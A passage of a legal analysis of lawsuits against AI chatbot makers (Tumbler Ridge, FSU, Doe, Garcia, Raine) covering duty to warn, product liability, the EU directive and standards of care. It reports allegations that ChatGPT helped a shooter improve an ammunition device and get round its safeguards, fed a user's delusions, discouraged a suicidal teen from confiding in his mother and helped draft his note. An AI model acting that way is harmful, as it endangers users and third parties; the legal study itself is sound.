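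In its motions, OpenAI argues that the claims belong in British Columbia because the witnesses and records are there and the cases involve the province's police, schools, mental health treatment and gun regulation (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). American judges can dismiss a case in favour of a more suitable foreign court, and they give less weight to a foreign claimant's choice of an American court.

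The families can reply that the case is about a decision at a company headquartered in San Francisco. The province's own suit also makes it harder for OpenAI to rely on the province's interest in a local trial. Where the case is heard matters financially to both sides, because Canadian courts cap damages for pain and suffering and rarely award large punitive damages. A dismissal on this ground would not decide whether OpenAI owed a duty.

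On 3 December, the federal judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered that the chat logs be released on 8 December. OpenAI and Altman had asked her to keep them sealed, citing among other things the police investigation and British Columbia's privacy law. According to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), she noted that neither the RCMP nor the province had asked for the logs to stay sealed. She allowed the parties to withhold conversations about making explosives and other weapons. But she refused to remove sexual material, because a central issue is how ChatGPT responded to someone who had identified herself as a minor with mental health problems.

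The logs may show how specific the threats were and whether they pointed to the school. They may also matter for a claim over what ChatGPT did, which would not rely on *Tarasoff*. According to The Canadian Press, Mother Jones has reported that ChatGPT advised Van Rootselaar on improving an ammunition device and on getting round its safeguards. The families can bring this claim if they can prove that the help contributed to the attack.

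### What Canadian law would ask

A Canadian court would ask whether the harm was foreseeable and whether the relationship between OpenAI and the victims was close enough to justify a duty. It would then consider any wider policy reasons against imposing that duty. Outside Quebec, Canadian law has no general duty to rescue.

In *Childs v. Desormeaux* (2006), a guest drove drunk from a private party and badly injured a teenager in another car. The Supreme Court of Canada held that the hosts owed the teenager no duty. It distinguished them from three groups that can owe a duty: people who invite others into a danger they control, people who supervise someone vulnerable, and businesses with implied responsibilities to the public. Bars belong to the last group. They owe a duty to other road users because they profit from selling alcohol and can watch how much their customers drink.

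The Tumbler Ridge families would compare OpenAI with a bar. The comparison works fairly well if ChatGPT fed Van Rootselaar's interest in violence or helped her prepare. If she only told ChatGPT about plans she would have had anyway, OpenAI is more like the hosts.

The families would also have to prove that OpenAI should have foreseen this kind of injury. In *Rankin's Garage & Sales v. J.J.* (2018), a garage had left a car unlocked with its keys inside. Two teenagers stole it and crashed, and one suffered a serious brain injury. The Supreme Court held that the garage owed him no duty, because the evidence showed only that theft was foreseeable. The June 2025 flag for planning gun violence would be much better evidence that injury was foreseeable.

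Canadian law may also help define "imminent". In *Smith v. Jones* (1999), a psychiatrist examining an accused man for his lawyer learned that the man planned to kill women who sold sex in Vancouver. The Supreme Court held that a clear, serious and imminent danger can override even lawyer-client confidentiality. It said a threat can be urgent enough to count as imminent even if the attack is some time away. The decision permits disclosure but doesn't require it, so it helps the families mainly by undermining the argument that OpenAI had to stay silent.

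An English court would probably be less willing to impose a duty to warn. In *Palmer v. Tees Health Authority* (1999), the Court of Appeal rejected a claim against a health authority whose patient had abducted and killed a four-year-old girl. The authority could not have identified her as a possible victim beforehand, so it had no one to warn.

### Florida State University

The gunman who opened fire at Florida State University in April 2025 had allegedly consulted ChatGPT for advice. Florida's attorney general is criminally investigating OpenAI, and several people have brought civil suits, including a survivor who sued OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies in August 2026 (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*).

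OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss one of these suits, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). If no employee had read the conversations, this defence is much stronger than the one OpenAI has in Tumbler Ridge. Florida law also helps OpenAI. In *Boynton v. Burglass* (1991), a state appeal court refused to adopt *Tarasoff* even for psychiatrists, although the legislature has since required them to report specific threats to the police.

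The claimants therefore have good reason to focus on what ChatGPT allegedly did. Under *McCain v. Florida Power* (1992), a defendant whose own conduct creates a foreseeable zone of risk owes a duty to the people within it. One widow alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack that killed her husband. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports her argument that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct.

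### Doe v. OpenAI and negligent entrustment

A woman using the name Jane Doe sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 9 April 2026. She alleges in her complaint, *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), that ChatGPT convinced her former boyfriend that he had discovered a cure for sleep apnoea and that powerful people were watching him. He also used it to produce dozens of pseudo-clinical reports about her, one of which gave her an integrity score of 26% and him 96%. He allegedly sent such reports to her family, friends and business contacts.

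According to the complaint, OpenAI deactivated his account on 28 August 2025 for activity involving "Mass Casualty Weapons". It rejected his appeal later that day, but restored his account and apologised the next day. In a later complaint about his subscription, he sent OpenAI a link to one of the reports, which gave Doe's full name. On 13 November Doe wrote to OpenAI, identified him as her stalker and asked it to ban him permanently. OpenAI replied that her report was "extremely serious and troubling", but she heard nothing more. In the following weeks he allegedly threatened her life, and police arrested him in January 2026 on charges that included communicating bomb threats.

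Doe alleges in her complaint that the employee who restored the account in August had reviewed a conversation titled "Violence list expansion". Her evidence for that title is a screenshot the user sent her about four weeks later. She did not have his chat logs, so the conversation may not have existed when the employee restored the account.

A criminal court found the man unfit to stand trial, but on 8 April 2026 it ordered his release because the state had not moved him to a mental health facility in time. OpenAI suspended his account that day. In *Doe OpenAI Ex Parte Application for TRO* (2026), Doe still asked the court to make OpenAI keep him off its products and ensure that he had no new accounts. On 13 April, Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the account suspended until a hearing on 6 May and to give Doe's lawyers the chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account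 of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026).

This order was temporary, required OpenAI to continue something it was already doing, and did not settle whether OpenAI had owed Doe a duty in 2025.

Even so, the law professor Eugene Volokh objects to the procedure in *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). He accepts that OpenAI can ban a user on its own initiative, but argues that a court order to do so restricts the speech of a man who was not a party to the case and had no chance to respond. He thinks an emergency order might still be justifiable if a court has found the person to be seriously ill and to have committed a crime.

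Doe's first claim is for negligent entrustment, which means carelessly giving something to a person likely to use it dangerously. The usual example is lending a car to an obviously drunk driver. The claimant must show that the defendant knew, or should have known, that the person was unfit to have it. The no-rescue rule does not bar this claim because the claim is based on something the defendant did rather than on a failure to help.

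The timing helps Doe, who can argue that OpenAI entrusted the man with ChatGPT when it restored his account after its own systems had flagged him. OpenAI also supplies the service continuously, so it can withdraw access, unlike someone who has already sold a gun. A court would still have to decide whether an online service can be entrusted to someone. Doe would then have to connect the harm to the man's use of ChatGPT, which is easier for the reports than for the voicemails he left.

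The theory faces a further obstacle in Tumbler Ridge, because OpenAI had withdrawn the first account and says it did not know about the second. The families would have to show that OpenAI should have recognised a returning user.

### How the duty changes with what the company knows

Suppose no system flags the man's messages about his former colleague. To hold that the company should have known about them, a court would have to decide that the company must search private conversations for threats. *Tarasoff* doesn't impose that duty. The company can still be liable if its assistant helped the man plan the attack.

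An automated flag gives the company some reason to investigate. Since most flags for rare dangers are false alarms, a flag alone can hardly oblige the company to call the police, but ignoring a long series of them is harder to defend. In *Gavalas v. Google*, a wrongful death suit from March 2026, a father alleges that Google's systems flagged his son's Gemini account 38 times in five weeks and that Google never restricted it. Lior thinks this could support a duty to protect the user. Given *Nally*, California courts would probably resist imposing a duty to report suicide risk.

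Human review makes the most difference to whether there was a duty to warn. If a trained reviewer reads the messages and concludes that the man means to attack an identifiable colleague, the situation closely resembles *Tarasoff*, and calling the police takes little effort. A court could reasonably impose a duty at this point, though the argument for one is weaker if the reviewer had real doubts. A threat against "people at a school" raises the problem in *Thompson*, but calling local police would be far more practical than warning everyone in a neighbourhood.

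A victim's warning can give the company facts it could not otherwise know. Doe could tell OpenAI that the man was stalking her and that the reports about her were false. In *Ewing v. Goldstein* (2004), a California appeal court already held that a therapist's duty to warn can arise from what a patient's close relative reports.

A warning would have told Doe little, because she already knew the user was dangerous and he had copied her into his emails about the weapons flag. She needed OpenAI to stop giving him access to ChatGPT. A warning would have mattered more to other people he might have targeted. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Should Court Order OpenAI to Cut off ChatGPT Access* (2026), her lawyers argue both that OpenAI should have warned the people named in his chats and that it should not have restored his account. The second argument is probably better, because it concerns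 something OpenAI did.

### Privacy and needless police visits

Privacy law rarely justifies silence in a real emergency. The US Stored Communications Act limits the disclosure of electronic communications, but lets providers tell the authorities about an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury. In the Tumbler Ridge litigation, OpenAI did not persuade Corley that the Act applies to ChatGPT. Canada's federal privacy law also has an emergency exception.

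The better reason for caution is that a company's mistaken warning can harm the user. Armed officers may arrive at the home of a novelist, or of a teenager who was venting about a teacher. American police have killed people during welfare checks, and people in a mental health crisis are at particular risk. The user may also lose a job or be afraid to confide in anyone again.

Doe's case shows how a conversation can mislead. One of the man's chats was titled "Fetal suffocation calculation", which sounds like a plan to kill. Volokh, who looked at the exhibits, suspects that the title referred to the man's theory that sleep apnoea in pregnant women deprives fetuses of oxygen. The man may still have been dangerous, but a reviewer who relied on that title would have misunderstood why.

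Lior warns that compulsory scanning could give governments access to sensitive conversations and, in some situations, breach the Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, is more worried about leaving companies to regulate themselves and favours requiring them to report violent threats. Several proposed laws would require such reports.

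A company has options short of calling the police. It can have a specialist read more of the conversation, or train the assistant to challenge the user's plan and ask whether they have anyone to talk to. It can also suspend the account, though that may not reduce the danger and can leave the company knowing less about the user. After OpenAI banned Van Rootselaar, she continued on another account, which OpenAI says it did not know she had.

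## Test the assistant as a defective product

Under strict product liability, a claimant does not have to prove that a careless decision led to a harmful answer. The no-rescue rule is also less of an obstacle, because a company that puts a dangerous product on the market has already acted. Families suing OpenAI over a death therefore tend to plead strict liability alongside negligence.

The rules on defective products were developed for things like cars and power tools, and an assistant may not count as a product.

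### Product or service

The usual American definition of a product, from section 19 of the Third Restatement's volume on products, is "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption". Other things, such as electricity, count if people distribute and use them in a way sufficiently similar to tangible personal property. Services are not products, even when provided commercially.

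An assistant fits this definition awkwardly. ChatGPT is intangible, and a user who types a question and gets a reply from OpenAI's computers seems to be consulting someone. But OpenAI also supplies one model to hundreds of millions of people who can't inspect it, which is rather like supplying electricity. Many of them pay nothing, but that probably doesn't matter, because sellers can be strictly liable for free samples too.

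When a transaction mixes a product and a service, California courts look at its main purpose. In *Ferrari v. Grand Canyon Dories* (1995), a passenger hurt on a river trip sued the rafting company over the design of its raft. An appeal court held that the company was not strictly liable because it had sold her a trip, which is a service. OpenAI can argue that its users likewise come for answers, not software. The claimant can reply that OpenAI, unlike the rafting company, made the product it supplied. The furniture shop with the customer-service bot has a better claim to the rafting company's defence, since it was selling beds and another company made the model.

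### Designs and ideas

An assistant's words may not count as a product even if its software does. American courts have generally refused to treat ideas as products, as the mushroom-book case illustrates. In *Wilson v. Midway Games* (2002), a mother alleged that a video game had inspired a player to stab her son. The court rejected her product liability claim because the harm came from what the game expressed.

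But the way a maker presents information can be a defect. *Aetna v. Jeppesen* (1981) concerned a pilots' chart for landing at Las Vegas. Its figures were correct, but it drew two views of the approach as if to the same scale, although one covered a far greater distance. After a plane crashed, a federal appeal court treated the chart as a defective product. In *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022), a man hit by a driver for the ride service alleged that the app's design had distracted the driver. A Florida trial court similarly held that the app was a product for this purpose, because he was not complaining about any idea in it.

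One way to apply this distinction is to ask whether the company could fix the defect without suppressing a particular fact or opinion, as it could by adding an age check. If the student complains only that the assistant called the dose harmless, the alleged defect is a sentence, and the claim looks like *Wilson*. The student has a stronger claim by alleging that the model tends to tell users what they hope to hear, or that it answers questions about overdoses confidently without asking which drug they took. Those faults would affect many conversations, whatever the exact wording.

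Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, would probably not accept that solution. He told the New York Times that the people who decide what a chatbot says make the same kinds of choices as other publishers (The Star's *After deaths, lawsuits against AI companies test a new strategy*). If he is right, a model's tendency to agree is as much an editorial choice as a newspaper's tone, and little of the model's design may be left to call defective. His argument seems stronger for a deliberate choice about what to say on a subject than for a tendency that the engineers neither chose nor wanted.

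### What the Garcia order decided

The leading chatbot ruling concerns Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida. In April 2023 he started using Character.AI, a companion chatbot on which users talk to invented characters. He mostly talked to characters based on *Game of Thrones*. According to his mother, Megan Garcia, he became addicted within months. He left his school basketball team and wrote in a journal that he could not go a day without one of the characters. His parents took him to a therapist, who knew nothing about the app and blamed social media.

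In February 2024 his parents confiscated his phone. He found it five days later and told the character that he could come home to her right now. The character encouraged him to, and he killed himself moments later.

In May 2025, the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida (2025) let most of Garcia's suit proceed. It held that Character.AI was a product so far as her claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". Garcia had complained that the app did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and made its characters imitate human habits such as stuttering. The court treated these as complaints about design, and the characters' sexual messages and remarks about suicide as content.

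The court added that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects". That reasoning is too broad if it means that any harmful sentence a designed system produces is a design defect. It's more convincing about the missing age check, which might explain why a 14-year-old was having these conversations. But an age check would not have stopped an assistant from giving an adult wrong advice about tablets.

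The court also kept Google in the case. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed technology to Character.AI's model and supplied computing hardware the app needed to run, and the court accepted that this could make Google liable as a component maker. A developer whose model runs inside another company's app could face the same claim.

In January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle, before any appeal court had reviewed the order or a jury had decided whether the app was defective. The court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the suit (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). Nolan (2026) reports in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* that the companies were settling several other families' suits at the same time. Goldman had warned in *Addiction Lawsuit Against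 Character AI Can Proceed* that early wins of this kind might give claimants false hope.

Treating an app's design, but not its ideas, as a product works for general-purpose assistants as well as companion apps. The missing age check is also relevant if the user is a child. The rest of Garcia's list is less useful, because ChatGPT doesn't normally pose as a queen or insist that it is human. A claimant suing over a general-purpose assistant therefore has to find other design choices that made it dangerous. A California court also doesn't have to follow a federal judge's reading of Florida law.

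### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine's parents, Matthew and Maria, have tried to identify such choices. Adam, a 16-year-old from California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024. By November he was telling it about suicidal thoughts. His parents allege that it encouraged him to think positively at first, but gave him information about suicide methods from January 2025.

Adam attempted suicide more than once that March and told ChatGPT about it. It sometimes advised him to get medical attention, but it also allegedly discouraged him from telling his mother how he felt. When he wanted to leave a sign in his room so his family would step in, it allegedly urged him not to, and it later helped him draft a suicide note. He died on 11 April 2025. His parents found the conversations on his phone, and in August they sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco.

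Much of the Raines' case concerns decisions that OpenAI allegedly made before Adam used ChatGPT. They say its 2022 guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse to discuss self-harm. They say new guidelines required it not to end such conversations in May 2024, shortly before OpenAI released GPT-4o, the model Adam used. OpenAI also allegedly instructed the model to assume that users meant well, which made it easy for Adam to get answers by saying that he was building a character. The Raines accuse the company of cutting safety testing short to release the model sooner, and of giving it humanlike language and false empathy to keep people using it.

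The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm and that nothing happened as a result. This is probably the Raines' best argument that they are suing over a design, because OpenAI could have connected its detector to something that changed the conversation without suppressing any idea. The information about methods is harder to classify because the harm came from the content.

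OpenAI filed its answer in November 2025. According to The Star, it denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death and argued that ChatGPT is a service, so product liability law does not apply. It also invoked the First Amendment. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide* quotes another defence, "unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT", which relies partly on a policy against using it for suicide or self-harm.

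The claim that this use was unforeseeable looks weak, because OpenAI had a rule against it and software to detect it. The Raines' lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act" (Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025)). The service argument is much more serious, since OpenAI could use it to defeat the strict liability claims in every similar case.

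### California's two tests for a design

Since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a claimant in California has had two ways to prove a defective design. Under the consumer-expectation test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when someone uses it in a foreseeable way. Under the risk-benefit test, it is defective if the risks of the design outweigh its benefits. Unusually, once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the company has to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. In many other states, and under the Third Restatement, claimants must prove that a reasonable alternative design existed.

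The California Supreme Court limited the consumer-expectation test in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994). In a collision, a wheel of Terri Soule's Camaro broke loose and drove the floor up into her feet, badly injuring her ankles. The court held that ordinary drivers have no idea how a car's frame should behave in such a crash, so the jury needed expert testimony and the risk-benefit test. Consumer expectations are enough when ordinary drivers can judge the failure themselves, as when a car explodes at a traffic light.

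Some of the allegations in *Raine* resemble the exploding car example. Most people would expect a homework assistant not to discourage a suicidal boy from confiding in his mother, and they don't need an engineer to judge that. But whether ChatGPT should have detected that his story about building a character was false is a technical question, like the strength of the Camaro's frame.

The student with the tablets falls in between. Ordinary users know that assistants make mistakes, and ChatGPT displays a notice about this, but they may still expect an assistant not to guess about an overdose. As people learn that chatbots are unreliable, they expect less, so under the consumer expectations test a product can become less defective in law while staying just as dangerous. The risk-benefit test avoids this problem.

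### A safer mode for crisis conversations

In the risk-benefit test, a jury can consider how serious the danger is, how likely it is to cause injury, whether a safer design was feasible, what that design would have cost, and what drawbacks it would have had for the product and its users.

Suppose the Raines propose that when ChatGPT detects signs of suicidal planning, it should hand the conversation over to a slower model that OpenAI has trained and tested for crises. This model would read the whole conversation, not just the last message, and would refuse to discuss methods even if the user said it was for a novel. But it would keep talking to the user, ask about immediate danger, and suggest people to contact.

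The first factor is about as serious as possible because the danger is death. Likelihood is harder to establish. A million or more people show signs of suicidal planning each week, and nobody knows how many of them the ordinary mode makes worse.

To show feasibility, the Raines could point out that OpenAI announced almost exactly this in September 2025, when it said it would start routing some sensitive conversations to its slower reasoning models. In California, a claimant can use a company's later improvements to prove strict liability, though not negligence (*Ault v. International Harvester*, 1974). OpenAI might respond that the technology was not ready while Adam was alive, but it had released its first reasoning model in September 2024, the month he started using ChatGPT.

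The effect on other users depends on the detector. The imaginary one from earlier catches 90% of people who are discussing suicidal plans and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Applied to 800 million weekly users, it would correctly move about 1.08 million people to the safer mode, miss 120,000 and wrongly move about 8 million. The roughly 9 million people moved are a little over 1% of users. If they use ChatGPT as much as everyone else, and the slower model costs ten times as much to run, OpenAI's running costs would rise by about a tenth. That's a lot of money, but probably not enough to make the design unreasonable.

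The 8 million include nurses checking toxic doses, novelists, and people mourning a relative who killed themselves. They would get slower and more guarded answers, which some would find insulting. There would be about seven of them for every person the detector correctly moved. If the safer mode made a real difference to only one in a thousand of the people it correctly reached, it would still help about 1,080 people a week, with roughly 7,400 others inconvenienced for each person helped. A jury would probably accept that trade if the inconvenience is a slow answer and the help saves a life.

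The result changes if the safer mode just ends the conversation and displays a helpline number. That design burdens the people it is supposed to protect, and none of Ajmani and colleagues' respondents reported contacting a helpline. Users might also learn to hide their intentions or switch to a less careful chatbot. This matters in *Raine* because the safeguard that OpenAI allegedly removed was a refusal to continue. The Raines may have a stronger case if they argue for a better conversation rather than the old refusal.

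A claimant has to propose a design that would have prevented the injury in question, and a detector for suicidal planning would not have done that for everyone who is suing. It would have missed Scott Winters, who was asking about his groin, and might well miss a student who took too many tablets by accident. A similar mode for medical emergencies would have to pick out dangerous symptoms from a huge number of harmless ones, so its false alarms could be much more common.

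### Whether anyone was warned

A product can also be defective because it lacks an adequate warning. In *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas* (1991), an asbestos case, California's Supreme Court held that a manufacturer is strictly liable for failing to warn of a risk only if it knew of the risk or the best scientific knowledge of the time would have revealed it. This brings the claim close to negligence and makes it important when the company knew of the risk.

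On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. If it knew that in early 2025, it could have given a specific warning to parents whose children talked to ChatGPT for hours. The general notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes would not have told them this, because most people would take it to mean wrong dates or bad arithmetic, not that the assistant might go along with a teenager's plan to die.

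OpenAI also argues that ChatGPT directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. These referrals may help OpenAI defend ChatGPT's design, and they will matter a great deal in the dispute over what caused his death. But referring someone to a helpline for suicidal thoughts does not warn them or their parents about ChatGPT itself.

A warning claim also fails if the warning would have changed nothing. Garcia alleged that she would have kept Sewell off the app if she had known the dangers, and the Florida court accepted this as enough at that stage. The defendants objected that she had not alleged that she usually read warnings or monitored her son's use of technology, but the court knew of no rule requiring her to allege this. At trial, she would have had to prove that she would have kept him off the app. An adult who clicked through a warning at sign-up and then used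 the assistant alone for a year would find it much harder to prove that a warning would have changed anything.

For the student, the only useful warning is one that appears in the conversation, such as "I can't tell whether this dose is safe, so call poison control now." Giving that warning requires changing how the assistant behaves. Under the Third Restatement, a company that could reasonably have designed a risk out of its product normally cannot rely on a warning instead. So a company that could have trained its model to answer this way gains little from small print below the chat window.

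### The coordinated California cases

*Raine* is now part of the coordinated California proceeding, Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding 5431. Each claimant still has a separate case and must prove their own injury, but the judge can decide the common legal questions once. Judge Stephen Murphy coordinated the first twelve suits in his order of 3 February 2026 in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. OpenAI supported coordination, while the Raines and First County Bank, the claimant in another of the suits, opposed it.

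Murphy also paused all challenges to the claimants' pleadings until a permanent judge took over. This delayed the ruling both sides most need, on whether ChatGPT is a product. The court does not appear to have decided that question by early December.

The lawyers who asked for coordination described the common defects as humanlike mannerisms, excessive agreement with users, prompts to keep the conversation going, a memory that stores intimate details, and round-the-clock availability that can replace human relationships. Some of these are easier to attack than others. A jury may see little benefit in an assistant that agrees with a delusion. Memory is more useful, since an assistant that remembers a user's medication can give better advice in an emergency. Constant availability seems the hardest of the five to attack, because it is what people with nobody to call at night value most.

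A federal ruling in a related case did not decide the question either. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT had reinforced his delusions. OpenAI argued that his estate's suit should not proceed because the family had also sued in a state court. Judge Richard Seeborg rejected that argument on 13 April, so the federal case can continue (The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*).

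### The verdict against Meta and YouTube

The closest guidance in California comes from lawsuits over social media, and it's mixed. In the Superior Court of California's *Social Media Cases* (2023), Judge Carolyn Kuhl dismissed the product liability claims of young people who said the platforms had addicted them, but let them sue for negligence. A month later, a federal judge in the same state assessed similar claims feature by feature and found that some features, such as age checks and parental controls, were enough like physical products for claims about them to proceed.

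In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that harmed a young woman known as K.G.M. (SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*). She had also sued Snap and TikTok, which settled before jury selection (Bloomberg Government's *TikTok Joins Snap Settling Youth Addiction Suit Before Trial*, 2026).

The verdict shows that jurors will blame a platform's design for an injury and disregard the posts that users saw on it, and that a technology company can win the argument that its platform is not a product and still lose the case. The verdict does not establish that ChatGPT is a product, because the jury decided a negligence claim, and SCOCAblog still had to argue that California should extend product liability to platform features.

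The comparison with an assistant is also imperfect. Meta's users write most of what appears on Facebook and Instagram, so a jury can separate the endless feed from the posts in it. ChatGPT writes its own replies, so OpenAI cannot argue that somebody else wrote them, but the design is also harder to separate from the content of the replies. The student, who read one bad answer, can use very little of K.G.M.'s case, although a good deal of it would help someone suing over hours of compulsive use.

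### The EU's new rules

EU legislation has settled most of the product question. The new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and it defines software as a product. Under its recitals, which guide courts' interpretation, this includes AI systems and software used over the internet. OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is a service would therefore probably fail in Europe. Liability is strict, and companies can't exclude it in their terms. It covers death, physical injury and medically recognised damage to psychological health, which could include a psychosis that an assistant made worse.

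A product is defective under the directive if it does not provide the safety a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Judges must consider its reasonably foreseeable use, the needs of the people it is meant for, and any ability to keep learning after its release. Foreseeable use includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, and the recitals give the behaviour of children as an example. So a policy against discussing self-harm would do little to protect a company from liability if its users include teenagers. Warnings also cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

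The directive's rules on evidence may matter even more, because claimants in much of Europe cannot demand a company's internal documents as American claimants can. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes this if the product did not meet a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury, or if an obvious malfunction caused the harm during foreseeable use.

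A further presumption seems especially suited to language models. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, even after disclosure, the claimant need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the court must then presume it. The company can rebut any of these presumptions. Together they would give a European student much of what Ramakrishnan wants from his malfunction doctrine, although the company would no doubt deny that a fluent wrong answer is an obvious malfunction.

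The biggest uncertainty is how the directive treats information. Under the recitals, information is not a product, so the directive does not cover the content of an e-book, for example. The EU's Court of Justice had already taken this view of the older rules in *Krone* (2021). An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to treat rheumatic pain by applying grated horseradish for two to five hours, instead of minutes. A reader followed the advice and suffered a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product merely because it contained bad health advice.

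An assistant's wrong advice about tablets probably differs from the newspaper's wrong advice about horseradish, because the newspaper only carried a columnist's mistake, while the assistant's software composed the answer. If everything an assistant writes were excluded as information, the directive's coverage of AI systems would do very little for chatbot users. But an AI company would say the two cases are the same, and the directive's text is not clear on the point, so a national court may well have to refer the question to the Court of Justice.

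The starting date will also cause disputes. GPT-4o is too old for the new rules, and a model first released in 2027 is covered. It is less clear whether the rules cover an assistant that has kept its name since 2022 while the model behind it changed. The directive treats a substantially modified product as a new one. Replacing the model should count as a substantial modification, but a small change to the assistant's instructions may not.

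None of this applies in England, where the Consumer Protection Act 1987 covers goods and electricity and probably leaves out software that people use only online. Canada's common-law provinces have no strict product liability in tort, so a claimant there would have to prove that the company was careless.

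## Set the standard of care and measure conduct against it

If a court accepts that the company owed the student a duty of care, the student must still prove breach, and a wrong answer alone does not prove it. The court has to decide how well the assistant should have handled the message before it can judge whether the company trained and tested the assistant well enough. Courts usually set this standard by imagining someone else in the defendant's position.

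### A layperson, a trained helper or a clinician

The most lenient comparison is with a sensible layperson, whom English judges often describe as a passenger on the Clapham omnibus (Harder, 2022). One argument for this standard is that the company never claimed to have medical training. In *Philips v. William Whiteley* (1938), a woman developed an infection after a jeweller pierced her ears. The judge expected only the care of a jeweller, and thought that a customer who wanted a surgeon's precautions should go to a surgeon. OpenAI makes much the same point when it answers lawsuits by saying ChatGPT is not a doctor.

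Like the sensible secretary discussed earlier, a layperson would have told the student to get medical help instead of guessing that the dose was harmless. But a layperson is a poor comparison for an assistant that explains in detail how the liver processes a drug, which few laypeople could do. Under section 12 of the Third Restatement, a court takes account of any skill or knowledge the defendant has beyond most people's. A company would struggle to persuade a court to apply a layperson's standard to a model that can recognise a dangerous dose.

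Scott Winters's lawyers want chatbots to meet the standard of a licensed physician. The classic English test for professionals, from a 1957 case about a psychiatric patient, requires the skill of "the ordinary skilled man exercising and professing to have that special skill" (quoted in isurv's *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee*). An assistant that claims to be a therapist fits that description, but one that disclaims medical skill while writing like a doctor is harder to classify. A doctor can also examine the patient and order a blood test, while the assistant has only what the user types.

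The clinician's standard may protect companies more than claimants expect. Under *Bolam*, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of doctors accepts what the doctor did as proper, although English courts can now reject a practice that has no logical basis. In a study that Peart and colleagues cite, three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot replies, and their ratings agreed poorly because some put safety first and others cared more about engagement or cultural context. Given this disagreement, a company could probably find respectable experts to defend many of its assistant's replies.

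A person with some training but no licence may be a better comparison than either. *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support* (Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) suggests the community helper, such as a teacher or religious leader who has learned to recognise a crisis, calm the person and connect them with help. An assistant that met this standard would ask directly about the danger and keep talking while it looked for help the user would accept. It would be open about its limits and recommend emergency care even if the user objected.

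An assistant can do these things in writing, and none of them requires a diagnosis. The standard also fits the English case about the hospital receptionist. Foster explains in *Whose duty of care?* that whether non-clinical staff have met a hospital's duty depends on what can reasonably be expected of them. For chest pain or an overdose, the closest equivalent would be the person who answers an emergency line. The proposal comes from people with an interest in it, since several work for Microsoft, which sells a chatbot, and two work for a company that trains people in suicide prevention. Even so, the trained helper seems the best general standard for an assistant that has not claimed or displayed greater skill.

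### The pharmacist comparison

For questions about drugs, a court could base an assistant's standard of care on the one for pharmacists. Like an assistant, a pharmacist often advises people without examining them, relies on what they say and refers harder problems to a doctor. American courts used to expect pharmacists to do little more than fill prescriptions correctly, but some now require more.

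In *Happel v. Wal-Mart* (2002), a pharmacy's computer contained a record that Heidi Happel was allergic to aspirin and related painkillers. The pharmacist gave her one of those painkillers anyway, without warning her or calling her doctor. The Illinois Supreme Court held that the pharmacy had a narrow duty to warn either Happel or her doctor, because it already had the information and a phone call was a small burden. The student can make a similar argument, having told the assistant how many tablets it was. The company did not have to investigate anyone, and a warning would have been even less of a burden than a phone call.

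In *Cottam v. CVS Pharmacy* (2002), the pharmacy had given a customer a list of a drug's side effects that left out a serious one. Massachusetts's highest court held that if a customer could reasonably take such a list as complete, the pharmacy had to make it complete. In Sam Nelson's last conversation, ChatGPT allegedly called a combination of drugs dangerous but then suggested a dose. A user who reads such a warning may assume that the dose already accounts for the danger.

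Pharmacists may also have to notice a pattern in a customer's refills. In *Hooks SuperX v. McLaughlin* (1994), the Indiana Supreme Court held that a pharmacist had a duty to stop refilling prescriptions for a dangerous drug when a customer was using it unreasonably fast. An assistant that remembers months of conversations may have similar evidence of a growing problem.

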